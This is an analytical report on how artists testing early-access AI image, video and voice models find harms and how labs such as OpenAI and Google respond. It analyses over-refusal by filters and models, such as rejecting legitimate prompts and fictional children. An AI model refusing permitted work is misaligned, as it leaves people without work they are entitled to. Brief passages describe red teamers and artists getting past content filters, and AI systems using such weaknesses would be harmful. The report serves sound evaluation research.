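| Type of harm | Do creative users find it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | Often | The sphinx, the monologue about Asian women and Wordcraft's reluctance to write mean characters |
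| Stereotypes | Often | Dramatron's female characters; the images of "a queer person" |
| Erasure | Often | The lesbian romance in Wordcraft; the "intimacy" images |
| Likeness misuse | Sometimes, if they know the person | A few incidents, and no systematic study |
| Imitation of artists | They raise it but rarely prove it | Concerns from the Wordcraft writers, the comedians and the Dramatron participants |
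| Deliberate abuse | Partly | Queer artists got past some filters, for their own purposes |
| Fraud | Probably not | No reported finding in these studies |
| Child safety | Probably not | No reported finding in these studies |
| Technical attacks | Mostly not | Simple rewording and repetition, but no systematic attacks |

*WeAudit* has the only useful numbers on how often people report each kind of harm. The students attached 167 labels for types of harm to their reports, of which 55.7% were for stereotyping and 23.9% for erasure. Race and gender together made up more than two thirds of the labels for affected groups. The students weren't artists, and the researchers had shown them examples from earlier audits of bias, so the figures partly reflect what the students had just learned to look for. The reports also suggest that ordinary users miss some harms even in the area where they are best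 at finding them. For example, no report combined age with sexual orientation, or disability with education.

The evidence on likeness misuse consists of incidents. A creator testing Seedance 2.0 found that it could imitate his voice from a photograph of his face, which he was well placed to notice because the voice was his own. An artist will also recognize a celebrity's face, but probably not an unknown actor's.

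Artists may not notice when a model imitates work they don't know. Writers noticed when Wordcraft suggested stories set in the worlds of *Doctor Who* and *Avatar*, because those are famous, but they were much less likely to recognize a sentence from an obscure novelist. One comedian objected that users could now ask a chatbot for jokes in the style of Sarah Silverman. Testing can't settle that objection, because it is about what the tool is for.

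The people who care most about imitation may not be testing the model. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*. Eight never used generative AI, and only two said they liked it. A lab that wants to know how its model affects these artists would have to ask them without expecting them to use it.

The entries for what creative users miss rest mostly on an absence of findings, which is weak evidence because none of the studies asked participants to look for fraud or child abuse. A stronger argument is that artists have different goals from people testing for deliberate abuse. The queer artists in the DALL·E 3 study got past filters, but they wanted pictures of their own lives and politics and could stop once they had one. A person testing for abuse has to keep going to find out how bad the output can get, as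 OpenAI's red teamers did when they found that fantasy and medical settings weakened Sora's protections against sexual content. A fantasy filmmaker could have found the same weakness by accident but would have had no reason to measure it.

Whether a fraud succeeds depends on the victim. A director can judge whether a fake newsreader looks convincing in a film, where the audience knows it is watching fiction, but cannot tell from that whether the same clip would persuade a pensioner to transfer money, or whether a criminal could cheaply make ten thousand versions of it. Child safety is even less suitable for this kind of testing. Sexual images of children are illegal in many countries even when a computer makes them, so artists should not try to produce them, and labs should not rely on artists to find them by accident.

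Technical attacks need methods that few artists have. The poet Allison Parrish searched the web for each of Wordcraft's suggestions before she put it in her story, in case it was someone else's text. This was a sensible way to protect one story, but to learn how much of its training data a language model has memorized, researchers have had to extract text from models systematically and compare it with the originals. Parrish couldn't see LaMDA's training data or the full instructions that Wordcraft was sending the model.

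## How a finding gets from the tester to the lab

An artist with early access who sees something wrong can flag the output, describe it in a chat channel or survey, or tell a member of staff. Some go public instead. If an artist does none of these, the lab's usage logs still contain some record of their use. Labs have published very little about who reads these reports and logs, so much of the evidence on these routes comes from short passages in system cards and from studies of similar reporting tools.

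### Flag buttons and support forms

A tester can flag an output in seconds. The lab then learns which output the tester objected to, and perhaps a category, but usually not what the tester was trying to make. OpenAI let Sora users report videos "they think may violate our guidelines", and used software and human reviewers to look for patterns of misuse. Although this works for someone who comes across another user's offensive video, it is poorly suited to an artist whose own innocent prompt produced one, because nobody broke a rule.

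A lab may notify someone other than the person who made a report. With Sora 2, OpenAI notified users when it took enforcement action and gave them a chance to respond, but its system card doesn't mention replying to the people who made the reports.

OpenAI also has a general form for reporting content. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared it with 11 other systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The form has 12 to 15 fields, 6 to 9 of them compulsory, and doesn't allow anonymous reports. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow them. Anonymity could matter to an artist who worries about losing their place in a program for complaining.

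A refusal is harder to report than a bad image, because there is nothing to flag. During the DALL·E 2 preview, Mozilla fellow Bogdana Rakova sent the prompt "OpenAI's DALL-E 2 feelings for environmental degradation" to an artist friend who had access. The system returned only a message that the prompt might not follow the content policy. Rakova recounts in *Computer says no* that the policy had 11 categories of forbidden content, and that "political", "deception" and "violence" all seemed possible reasons. The only way to complain was to email a support address, which she was reluctant to do because it "looks like a black hole". A lab might never hear about a probable over-refusal like this one because the user doesn't expect an answer, though the episode doesn't show how OpenAI handled such emails.

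### What DALL·E 2's flags counted

According to OpenAI's figures from May 2022, under 0.05% of downloaded or shared images were flagged, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations. If users downloaded or shared all 3 million images, there were fewer than 1,500 flags. If they downloaded or shared only one in ten, for example, there were fewer than 150 flags and at most about 45 violations.

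Users lost their accounts if a violation was confirmed, so the reviewers were deciding whether a person had broken the rules rather than whether the model had a fault. A stereotyped picture of a lawyer doesn't clearly belong in any of the 11 categories. If an artist had flagged one, a reviewer who followed the policy would probably have put it with the 70% of flags that were not violations, along with the false alarms.

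It also isn't clear whether artists did the flagging. Jang's post mentions both an automated detection system and a request that users flag "problematic generations", but doesn't specify which produced the figures. If software produced all the flags, the count includes no reports from artists.

That July, OpenAI acknowledged that early users had flagged biased images, but it didn't publish how many. The May figures are a rough measure of how often a trusted group broke the rules. They give little indication of how often the model treated people unfairly, and none of how often it refused a reasonable request.

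### Chat channels and surveys

In a chat channel, testers can explain what bothered them, and other testers can reply that they have seen the same thing. OpenAI gave some of the first DALL·E 3 users access through Discord, but the DALL·E 3 system card doesn't describe what they discussed or which staff read the messages.

The discussion forum in the *WeAudit* study gives a better idea of what such a channel can add. After the 45 students had filed their reports on Stable Diffusion, 17 of them posted 62 comments on 43 of the reports. Some comments added evidence, and others disagreed with the reports. For example, one student who disagreed pointed out that the angry men and angry women the model generated had very similar expressions. Of the nine people who commented most, seven had filed only one or two reports, so a lab that collected only reports would have heard little from them.

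The researchers showed the results to 10 people who evaluate generative AI at technology companies. Several said that expressions of surprise would help them decide what to fix first, and one said that a surprising fault was likely to get media attention if someone posted it on Twitter. Some companies probably do set priorities this way, but it favors startling faults over familiar ones. For example, a woman who has seen many sexualized pictures of women may report another without surprise.

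Surveys give a lab answers it can count, but they lose most of the detail. One practitioner's team had asked users to rate the bias of chatbots on a scale and then struggled to combine ratings that disagreed. Averaging can hide the most important answer. If four people rate a picture as harmless and the only person from the group it depicts finds it very offensive, the average rating is mildly offensive. The team was looking for ways to let people who disagreed talk to each other.

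### Conversations with staff

An interviewer can ask what the artist wanted, what came out instead and whether it happened again. Google's researchers learned about some of Wordcraft's faults this way. Another practitioner in the *WeAudit* study ran focus groups of four to six people because one person's story often reminded the others of something similar. But staff may have only their notes afterwards, and it is hard to reproduce a fault that an artist remembers only as "that weird clip last week".

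OpenAI's *Sora Alpha Artists* (2025) includes a rare first-hand account from two artists who tested Sora, given at an event the company hosted. One of them, Manuel Sainsily, who was born in Guadeloupe, said that he had also been in the DALL·E alpha, where testers helped make sure that "the training data is representative of the culture that we represent". Testers normally get a model after the company has trained it, so he may have meant that they told staff which images misrepresented their cultures. That would be the kind of finding a lab needs from artists, but outsiders can't check his account without knowing what the testers reported and what OpenAI did next.

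An artist is most likely to get some response through this route because staff can answer questions on the spot. The artist is less likely to learn the outcome, because a fix can take months and the program may have ended by then.

### Usage logs

Sainsily and his collaborator Will Selviz generated roughly 900 to 1,000 clips with Sora for one short film. No artist will write a report on each clip, but OpenAI could search all of them.

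In the logs from the DALL·E 3 trial, OpenAI found about 3,500 images of public figures, less than 2.6% of the total. It also found that the people in the images tended to be white, young and female. A single tester could have suspected either pattern, but measuring it required access to every tester's images.

A log doesn't record why the artist did something. Someone who abandons a disturbing clip leaves much the same trace as someone who abandons a dull one. A fault can also look like a success if the artist likes the result. When a newer OpenAI image model gave one of Sainsily and Selviz's characters a darker nose than in the original picture, they decided that they liked it. Selviz also said that making 900 clips didn't mean the model had failed 900 times, because trying things out was part of their process. An analyst who treated every discarded clip as a failure would therefore badly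 overcount failures.

Staff also have to know what to look for. Software can recognize celebrities and estimate the age of people in a picture, but it is much less likely to detect that DALL·E 3 got Mata Ortiz pottery wrong. An analyst who had never seen such pots would have no reason to check.

Testers are unlikely to hear back about something the lab finds in a log, since they never asked about it. They also may not want to contribute this way. In *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, the Sora artists objected to being treated as "training data" as well as unpaid testers. Making feedback voluntary doesn't address that objection, because artists add to the logs whenever they use the model, even if they skip the surveys.

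### From an artist's prompt to a safety test

Before it released Sora, OpenAI built tests for nudity, deceptive election content, self-harm and violence. The prompts came from three main sources:

- Prompts from the alpha phase showed how people actually used the model.
- Red teamers supplied adversarial prompts and unusual cases.
- GPT-4 wrote synthetic prompts for areas with few natural examples, such as innocent requests that produce sexualized videos.

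To run a test, OpenAI gives the model a prompt and applies filters to the prompt, the finished video or both. It can then change a safeguard and run the same prompts again. So if a filmmaker asked for a bedroom scene in April, got something far more explicit than she wanted and told nobody, her prompt could still help OpenAI adjust a filter in November.

OpenAI published some of the results in its system card. For each category, it reported the share of rule-breaking samples that were stopped by at least one of its filters. For nudity and suggestive content the share was 97.59%, so roughly five of about 200 samples got through. The system card doesn't specify how many of the 200 came from artists.

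This score also doesn't measure over-refusal, which artists' prompts are probably best at testing. Every sample in the calculation broke the rules, so a filter that blocked every video would score 100%. To measure over-refusal, a lab has to run legitimate prompts and count how many the filters block. The alpha phase must have produced plenty of legitimate prompts, but OpenAI published no such result for nudity. It did report that 88.8% of the items flagged by its filter against deceptive election content were real violations, but that test used about 500 synthetic prompts, and few filmmakers would have asked for that kind of material.

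The best evidence that alpha data adds something comes from DALL·E 3. OpenAI trained a classifier to detect sexual images and scored it on several sets of test data. A score of 100 means the classifier always ranks a sexual image above a harmless one, and 50 is no better than guessing. The first version scored 98.4 on a set from red teaming, which on its own would have suggested that the classifier was nearly finished, but it scored only 63.7 on the alpha set. After OpenAI improved the training data and settings, the scores rose to 98.8 on the red-team set and 85.1 on the alpha set.

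OpenAI didn't explain the gap. The red team's images may have been more blatant, since the company also had trouble with pictures in which only a small area was offensive. It didn't publish the size of the alpha set or how it chose the images, so the set may have contained unusually difficult cases.

Later system cards are less informative about this. OpenAI tested Sora 2 with thousands of adversarial prompts from red teaming and measured over-refusal, but its system card doesn't mention prompts from early users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes test prompts that the company designed to produce forbidden images. It also mentions new training to address "the feedback we've collected", without specifying whose feedback. These two cards don't show whether OpenAI still turns early testers' prompts into tests.

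### What makes a report usable

People often notice a harm before they can explain it. In a preliminary study for *WeAudit*, 11 people looked for harmful images from Stable Diffusion, and all of them struggled to say which part of an image was harmful and why. One saw that the "poor people" in a set of pictures were all dressed in the same style but couldn't explain why this seemed wrong, so the lab would have learned almost nothing from a flag on one of those pictures.

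The researchers also asked seven industry practitioners what they needed from a report. The practitioners wanted to know what the user had seen, why it was harmful and to whom. The *WeAudit* website therefore had users answer these questions in writing and also describe what the output would look like if the problem were fixed. Companies might not adopt the suggested fix, but the description often clarified what the user objected to. Users could also tick a box if the report was relevant to their own identity or to people they knew. One practitioner said this would make a report more credible without the company having to collect detailed personal data.

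All 10 practitioners who later read the students' reports found them useful, but they were only imagining how they would use them, since the reports weren't about their own products. Some also wanted a severity rating. The researchers thought that reports should also name a specific use for the image, because a picture that is harmless on a mood board could do damage in a school textbook.

Even with the written questions, dozens of the 164 reports were hard to interpret. The researchers paid 84 online workers to check them, and on average about 80% of the checkers could understand why the reporter found the output harmful. The researchers understood a few reports that most of the checkers didn't, and suspected that these reporters belonged to marginalized groups with few members among the checkers. A lab that throws out every report most reviewers find unclear may lose some of the reports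 it most needs from outsiders.

Good reports also take work. The students tried an average of five sets of prompts for each report, and took more than 12 minutes to submit their first. One practitioner thought it would be unfair to pay people only for finished reports, but worried that some would pretend to explore if the company paid for exploring.

### A flaw report, filled in

Longpre and colleagues designed a standard form for flaw reports after consulting 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found that people filing reports wanted a short form, while those receiving them wanted more detail. Their compromise has six required fields and up to 30 in total, depending on the answers to three opening questions.

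One of those questions is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form stops the report and directs the person to the right authorities, because even possessing or sending the evidence can be illegal. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave any guidance on this, although image and video models are especially prone to producing such material.

The example below uses the form's main fields. **The filmmaker, the model and the finding are all invented.**

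| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Has it already caused harm? | No |
| Could someone with bad intent use it? | No |
| Does it involve child sexual abuse material? | No |
| Reporter (required) | Filmmaker's name and email address |
| System (required) | Unreleased video model, build of 3 March, used in the web editor |
| Time (required) | 4 March, 2:10 to 4:45 p.m. |
| Type of flaw (required) | Biased output |
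| Description (required) | I asked for a detective aged sixty. In some clips she looks about thirty and her shirt is unbuttoned. |
| Impact (required) | Psychological: demeaning to older women |
| Session identifiers | Two sessions, with the codes shown in the editor |
| Steps to reproduce | Enter "A female detective, aged sixty, kneels beside a body in a kitchen" 40 times, then repeat with "male" |
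| Statistics | Fault in 11 of 40 clips of the woman and 0 of 40 of the man |
| People affected | Women, especially older women |
| Location | United Kingdom |
| Policy violated | None that I can find; there is no nudity |
| Evidence | The 11 clips, with the time at which the fault appears in each |
| Severity | Medium |
| Public disclosure | None; the program's terms don't allow it |

If the detective's sex made no difference, all 11 faulty clips would be ones with the female detective about once in 4,500 tests. That is strong enough evidence for the lab to investigate, but it should repeat the test, since the tester may have run it only because she had already seen a few bad clips.

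The entry on policy shows why the other routes might have missed this fault. The 11 clips contain no nudity, so the filters may have let them all through, and a reviewer who checked a flag against the content policy might have dismissed it. The usage logs would have contained all 80 clips, but not the filmmaker's complaint about them. Staff can use the session identifiers to find the exact clips and settings she describes. The build date also matters, because most existing systems collect only the model's name or leave the version to an open text box.

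This form was designed for models already in use, and one of its main purposes is to send a report to several companies and public databases at once. An artist with a confidentiality agreement would have to be careful with that feature, but the form also lets people save a report without sending it, so the filmmaker could give it only to the lab. Security researchers tried early versions with real flaws they had found. Longpre and colleagues fixed the problems that came up, but they haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

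### What labs make public

A public log of early testers' findings would list each report, what the lab decided and why. Longpre and colleagues found "little evidence" that AI developers make the reports they receive public, though they studied flaw reports in general, and a lab could conceivably publish its early testers' findings separately. OpenAI's system cards for DALL·E 3 and Sora come closest to such a log. Each has a short section describing several findings from early access and OpenAI's response, but neither gives the total number of reports received or lists those the company rejected or left unresolved. An artist who reported a fault that the card doesn't mention would not know whether anyone had read the report.

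## What changed after testers' feedback

An artist who never hears back from a lab can still check whether the released model has the fault they reported. But labs often change models before release, so if the fault is gone, the artist's report may not be the reason.

### A test for attribution

Early access is more likely to have caused a change if the lab named the finding, the change came after it, and the lab probably wouldn't have made the change anyway. Suppose a filmmaker reports in May that a video model undresses women in hospital scenes, and in June the lab adjusts a filter and credits the report. This would suggest that early access led to the change, unless red teamers had reported the same fault in March, in which case the lab might have adjusted the filter anyway.

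Whether a lab would have made a change without its testers is always a judgment, because nobody can rerun the release without them. It helps to know whether the lab was already aware of the problem or had a business reason to make the change anyway. Only the lab can say why it made the change. Outsiders can often check that a filter or watermark exists, but they usually have to take the lab's word for why it was added.

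Changes to safeguards also need to be separated from decisions about when a model is released, who can use it and which features it has. Those decisions depend on computing capacity and competition as well as safety, so they are harder to attribute to testers' feedback.

### DALL·E 2's diversity measure

In July 2022, OpenAI changed how DALL·E 2 handled prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI announced that it was applying a new technique "at the system level" but didn't explain what the technique did.

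Users worked out from pictures of signs that DALL-E 2's system was adding words to their prompts. According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman holding a sign that said "BLACK". The system had apparently added the word to the end of his prompt, and the model had used it as the text of the sign. A similar prompt produced a sign that said "FEMALE". An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the system added a race and gender to underspecified prompts, "with weights based on the world's population".

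OpenAI credited early users, saying their reports of biased images had "helped inform and evaluate" the measure. The timing fits that account, since the reports came before the measure, but OpenAI gave no example of a reported image. OpenAI would probably have introduced the measure anyway, because it already knew about the model's stereotypes when the preview began. It may still have learned from the reports which other prompts needed work.

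OpenAI also reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The figure is hard to interpret because the company didn't publish the share of users who said so before or after, the number of users it asked or the prompts it used. A rise from 1% to 12% would fit, as would a rise from 8% to 96%. The starting share can't have been much above 8%, since twelve times that is nearly everyone, so the figure does suggest that the earlier images looked very uniform.

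Outsiders couldn't run the comparison themselves. OpenAI declined to give New Scientist access to DALL·E 2 for its own tests, and Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told the magazine that this kind of secrecy made it hard for the public to judge how biased such models were. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the measure "a sticking plaster" because it didn't change the culture that had produced the training data. That is true, but the measure could still do some good if it kept working, because someone who asks for a picture of a CEO sees the picture and not the training data.

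Later studies suggest that OpenAI's measure often didn't work as its spokesperson described. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) found that at least 70% of the people in images from DALL·E 2 and its rival Stable Diffusion were white. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) divided occupations into five groups and found that white people made up more than half of DALL·E 2's images in every group. White people are well under half of the world's population, so neither result fits the weights the spokesperson described. The comparison is imperfect because the second study used software to classify faces by race, which makes mistakes, and some of the images in either study may have come from a version of the system without the measure.

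The 2023 study also found a likely reason why the measure failed. When the researchers asked DALL·E 2 for a "black mail carrier" or a "black crane operator", it sometimes generated images of white people. OpenAI's measure worked by adding words like "black" to prompts, so it could only help when those words affected the images.

Adding words to a prompt can also make a model overcorrect. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tested five image models with prompts meant to diversify the results. DALL·E 3's images of CEOs were close to balanced, at 40% Asian, 20% Black and 40% white, but its images of other occupations changed less. Grok-2, xAI's image model, showed few or no white people in several occupations.

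The models themselves are still biased. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examined 8,000 images from four versions of Stable Diffusion and found that the share of people who appeared white rose from 56.7% in the oldest version to 62.0% in the newest. Testers who flag all-white sets of lawyers are therefore likely to keep finding them.

### Tighter safeguards in DALL·E 3

The early-access trial of DALL·E 3 led to the best-documented tightening of a safeguard. After finding about 3,500 images of public figures in the trial's usage logs, OpenAI made ChatGPT refuse more requests for such images, extended its list of blocked names and added a filter that checked finished images for public figures. The filter was important because the early model could generate a celebrity from a prompt like "a famous pop-star", which contains no name to block.

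OpenAI tested the new safeguards in two ways. It first had GPT-4 write 500 prompts that asked for public figures. With the early version, 2.5% of the resulting images contained one, and with the release version none did. It then took 500 prompts from the trial that it had already found likely to produce public figures:

| Result with the release version | Share of the 500 trial prompts |
|---|---|
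| Image of a public figure | About 0.7% |
| Refused by ChatGPT | 33.8% |
| Refused by the image system | 29.0% |
| Image without a public figure | The rest, about 36.5% |

The safeguards worked, but they refused almost 63% of the trial prompts. OpenAI noted that these prompts asked for public figures less explicitly than the synthetic ones did, because they came from real use. Some users whose prompts were refused may have wanted an invented pop star. OpenAI didn't publish how many of the refused prompts were legitimate.

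OpenAI named the finding, gave numbers and wrote that it had extended the safeguards "based on these learnings". However, its red teamers had also found that the model could generate public figures nobody had asked for by name, so OpenAI would probably have added some of these protections without the trial. The trial added an estimate of how often the problem occurred in ordinary use, and realistic prompts for testing the solution. The changes also came more from the testers' use of the model than from their feedback.

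With sexual images, it is harder to tell whether early users or red teamers found the problems. The system card describes nudity in medical contexts as a fault that the trial revealed and OpenAI used to improve the system. But OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT* credits both groups together with exposing gaps in the safeguards, including for sexual imagery.

The trial also confirmed that DALL·E 3 had much the same bias as DALL·E 2, with too many white, young and female people. OpenAI revised the instructions that ChatGPT follows when it rewrites a user's prompt, so that it would describe more varied people. This raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0 on the company's test of how well the rewritten prompts matched its goals. A version with a second round of rewriting by another model scored 77.1, but OpenAI chose the simpler one after weighing speed, performance and the user's experience. The scores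 are only meaningful relative to each other, but the simpler version's gain was about a fifth of the other's.

Rewriting also introduced new faults. In one of OpenAI's examples, it put a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens in a picture about tiny potato kings. An illustrator would notice this at once, and might find it more annoying than the bias the rewriting was meant to correct.

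### Sora's watermark

In the clearest case of a lab crediting a change to artists' complaints, OpenAI loosened a safeguard in Sora, which put a visible, moving watermark on its videos by default. OpenAI wrote that feedback from artists had helped it understand how the watermark limited their work, and that this "informed our decision" to let paying users download videos without it. The files kept their C2PA metadata.

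OpenAI named the complaint, the people who made it and the change that followed. It might well have made the change anyway, because a company that wants to sell video to film studios has an obvious reason not to put a logo on every shot. But the system card mentions no other source for the decision, so the case for testers' influence is stronger here than for the diversity measure, where OpenAI already had its own evidence.

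The decision makes sense for filmmakers, who can't use a shot with a moving logo in a finished film. An artist who can't get a clean copy will crop the picture, paint over the mark or use another company's model. A visible watermark also gives limited protection against people who want to deceive, and if they can easily remove it, it mostly inconveniences honest users. After Sora 2 came out in September 2025, 404 Media's *Sora 2 watermark removers flood the web* reported on the spread of tools for removing its watermark.

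The argument for keeping a visible watermark alongside metadata is that the two protect different people. Anyone who watches a fake video of a riot can see a watermark, but metadata helps them only if it is still in the file and the website or app displays it. OpenAI also had a tool for tracing videos back to Sora, but only its own investigators could use it. Weatherbed argued in *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is* that C2PA metadata was not enough to keep people online from being misled by Sora's videos. A watermark that can be removed still stops some casual deception, because many people who repost a clip won't bother to remove it.

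The decision was also broader than the complaint. Artists had described a problem with professional work, but OpenAI exempted paying users in general, who could include someone making fake news footage. It could have limited clean downloads to artists it had vetted, though it would then have had to decide who counts as an artist.

Sora 2 seemed at first to reverse the decision. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) stated that "at launch, all outputs carry a visible watermark". But another OpenAI release, quoted in *OpenAI made a TikTok for deepfakes*, exempted some videos that ChatGPT Pro subscribers made on the web, unless the videos showed real people. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also reported that users on the $200-a-month Pro plan could download videos without the watermark. The post tested Sora 2's files for C2PA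 metadata too, and concluded that OpenAI's claim to embed it in every video was false. If that was right, some viewers lost the protection that was supposed to make up for the missing watermark.

By 23 March 2026, OpenAI had changed its wording. *Creating with Sora safely* (OpenAI, 2026) promised visible watermarks on "many outputs" and on every shared video made from a photograph of a real person. Treating those videos more strictly was reasonable, since a fake video of a real person can do more harm than one of an imaginary creature. OpenAI did not credit the change to artists, and the product shut down on 26 April.

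### Latitude and hidden limits in Sora

According to OpenAI, artists who tested Sora also influenced what the model was allowed to show. The company wrote that it had learned from early access that a storytelling tool would need to give artists "more flexibility" than ChatGPT did on some sensitive subjects. Independent researchers heard similar views from comedians and queer artists, who had found other models too cautious.

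OpenAI clearly attributed the change to testers' feedback, but it didn't list the subjects or explain how far it had relaxed the rules for them. Sora has closed, so outsiders can no longer test how far the rules changed themselves.

One of OpenAI's own tests shows that filters can block images the policy allows. Sora was supposed to reject uploaded images of real children but accept drawings and cartoons of children, provided they weren't sexual. The filter misclassified 323 of 1,050 fictional children as real, about 31%. An animator uploading drawings of a ten-year-old heroine would often have had them rejected, even though the policy allowed them. OpenAI acknowledged such mistakes and described its approach to minors as cautious. It didn't connect the test to anything artists had reported.

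Early use also led to stricter limits, but OpenAI gave even less detail about these. It wrote that watching how people used Sora had helped it identify areas that needed "more restrictive product-level mitigations", but it didn't name any of those areas. It also listed results from early users among the sources for its blocklists, alongside red teaming and earlier work on DALL·E. Publishing a blocklist would help people get around it, so some secrecy is reasonable. OpenAI could still have named a category, such as violence or celebrities, and said how many terms came from early users.

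OpenAI added one restriction on behalf of artists but did not attribute it to the artists in the program. When a user asked for a video in the style of a living artist, Sora rewrote the prompt. In the system card, OpenAI explains this by acknowledging that "some creators may have concerns". Many artists had been voicing such concerns publicly for years. DALL·E 3 already refused similar requests, so the policy was older than Sora's early-access program.

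### Who got in and when

OpenAI tied wider access to DALL·E 2 to what it learned during the preview. When it started admitting up to 1,000 people a week in May 2022, Jang wrote that the company hoped to go faster as it gained confidence in its safety system. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* cited a spokeswoman as saying that people with access numbered in the "low thousands". In July, the company announced that its improvements, including the diversity measure, had given it confidence to invite more people. It then set out to invite a million people from the waitlist "over the coming weeks".

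The order of events fits OpenAI's safety explanation, but it also fits a commercial one. The July beta introduced paid credits, at $15 for 115 prompts, and rival image generators were catching up. The safety explanation would have better support if OpenAI had admitted fewer people one week because testers had found something serious, but its posts about the preview don't describe such a week. Early users may have made the company more comfortable about expanding, but there is little reason to think they determined how fast it expanded.

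OpenAI also released Sora 2 by limited invitation at first. The system card doesn't mention artists, though they may still have used the model early. It credits OpenAI's internal red teamers with identifying new risks, and says feedback from outside testers in the company's Red Team Network led to changes in filters and blocklists. The first Sora card thanked artists alongside the red teamers, but the Sora 2 card thanks only OpenAI's own teams.

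The clearest case of outside advice slowing a release is Voice Engine, an OpenAI model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI developed it in late 2022 and first used it in products with preset voices made with professional voice actors. In March 2024 it previewed the riskier ability to copy a new voice. It had planned to offer this to as many as 100 developers through an application process, but gave it to only about 10. According to The Japan Times (2024), a spokesperson told reporters that the company had scaled back after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and "creatives".

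OpenAI named the groups and the change, but didn't say what any group had told it. The creative people it mentioned may have been advisers who had never used the model. Policymakers may also have had more influence, because OpenAI had been discussing the risks with them since the summer of 2023. So although Voice Engine is good evidence that outsiders can affect a release, it is only weak evidence that early testers affected this one.

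OpenAI intended the small preview to inform later safeguards. Its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) said that the partners had agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent, to get explicit approval from the original speaker and to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. The company hadn't yet decided whether to release the model widely.

OpenAI now offers an ability similar to the preview's, called Custom Voices. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access but still limited it to eligible customers. In October 2026, more than two and a half years after the preview, that limit still applied to voices copied from recordings, according to OpenAI's developer guide. The speaker has to record a fixed sentence giving consent, and the voice in that recording has to match the sample. Software can therefore check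 whether the preview's consent rule is being followed, although OpenAI doesn't credit this change to anything its partners found.

OpenAI has opened a less risky version to all customers of its developer platform. They can describe a voice in words, such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice", instead of supplying a recording. In its guide, OpenAI tells them not to ask for imitations of named people.

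### Which features reached the public

Creative users sometimes ask for the features that worry a lab most. In September 2022, OpenAI let DALL·E users upload and edit photographs of people, which it had blocked that summer. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) quoted the company's explanation that users missed trying out hairstyles on themselves, that a reconstructive surgeon had used DALL·E to show patients possible results, and that filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them.

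OpenAI cited both user demand and stronger filters against sexual, political and violent images as reasons for the change. The users' requests were unusually specific, though, and the change did what the filmmakers had asked for. By then DALL·E was in a large, invitation-only beta, so many of these users were closer to ordinary customers than to handpicked testers. The rules still forbade uploading a picture of someone without their consent, but PetaPixel pointed out that it was unclear how OpenAI would enforce this.

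With Sora, OpenAI was more cautious. Artists told the company that making videos from pictures of real people was a powerful tool. OpenAI acknowledged this in the system card but limited the feature to a pilot because of the potential for abuse. Only some users could upload pictures of people, the company monitored them closely, and it banned images of children. The artists' feedback may explain why OpenAI ran a pilot instead of dropping the feature.

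Sora 2 started with tighter rules. It blocked videos of real people unless they had created a "cameo", a version of their likeness that they could let others use and later withdraw. By March 2026, OpenAI also accepted photographs of family and friends if the user attested that the people in them had consented. This check is much weaker than the one for Custom Voices, because someone making a cruel video of an ex-girlfriend could falsely claim that she had consented. OpenAI described the change as allowing "more creative expression and connection", and didn't mention requests from artists.

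Other limits on the original Sora probably had little to do with testers. According to OpenAI's *Sora is here*, it was unavailable to people under 18 and to everyone in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. The geographical limit more likely reflects regulation than testers' feedback, though OpenAI didn't give a reason in that post.

### Genie 3 and Project Genie

Google DeepMind said it was giving a small group of academics and creators early access to Genie 3 to get their feedback as it continued to build its "understanding of risks and their appropriate mitigations" (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*).

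The public version was more limited than the model Google had announced:

| | Genie 3, August 2025 | Project Genie, January 2026 | Project Genie, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A small cohort of academics and creators | Adult Google AI Ultra subscribers in the US | Adult Ultra subscribers wherever the plan is sold |
| Length of a session | A few minutes | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Changing the world by text while exploring it | Yes | No | Not listed among the controls |

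Some of these limits could have been safety measures. If users could add characters to a world by typing, someone might start with a harmless park and then add something that a filter would have rejected at the beginning. A 60-second limit also leaves less time to make a world harmful. But Google didn't give these reasons, and the time limit may have been meant to save computing power.

Google doesn't credit testers with any of these restrictions, and Rivas and colleagues praised the testers only for their creative work with the model. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, a later page about the model, credits the company's internal responsibility team and no longer mentions the academics and creators. Google's *Get started with Project Genie* describes precautions for minors and uploaded photographs of people, and a button for flagging offensive output, but it doesn't explain where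 these came from either. The testers may have influenced all of this, but outsiders can't tell from what Google has published.

At least one restriction appeared only after the public release. A journalist named Peters had been using Project Genie to make worlds based on Nintendo games, but shortly before he published his article, it stopped generating worlds based on *Super Mario 64*. According to Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026), the system cited the "interests of third-party content providers". It isn't clear whether Google was reacting to his test, a complaint or something else. Trusted testers had had the model for more than five months, and at least one of them had probably tried Mario. Either nobody reported it, or Google didn't act on the reports until the product was public.

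### The cases compared

In the table, "tighter" means more protection or less access, and "looser" means the reverse. The ratings measure how well the public evidence connects a change to early users, so a low rating doesn't mean those users had no influence.

| Case | Change | Type | Direction | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2, bias | Race and gender added to some prompts | Safeguard | Tighter | Moderate: OpenAI credited users' flags but already knew of the bias |
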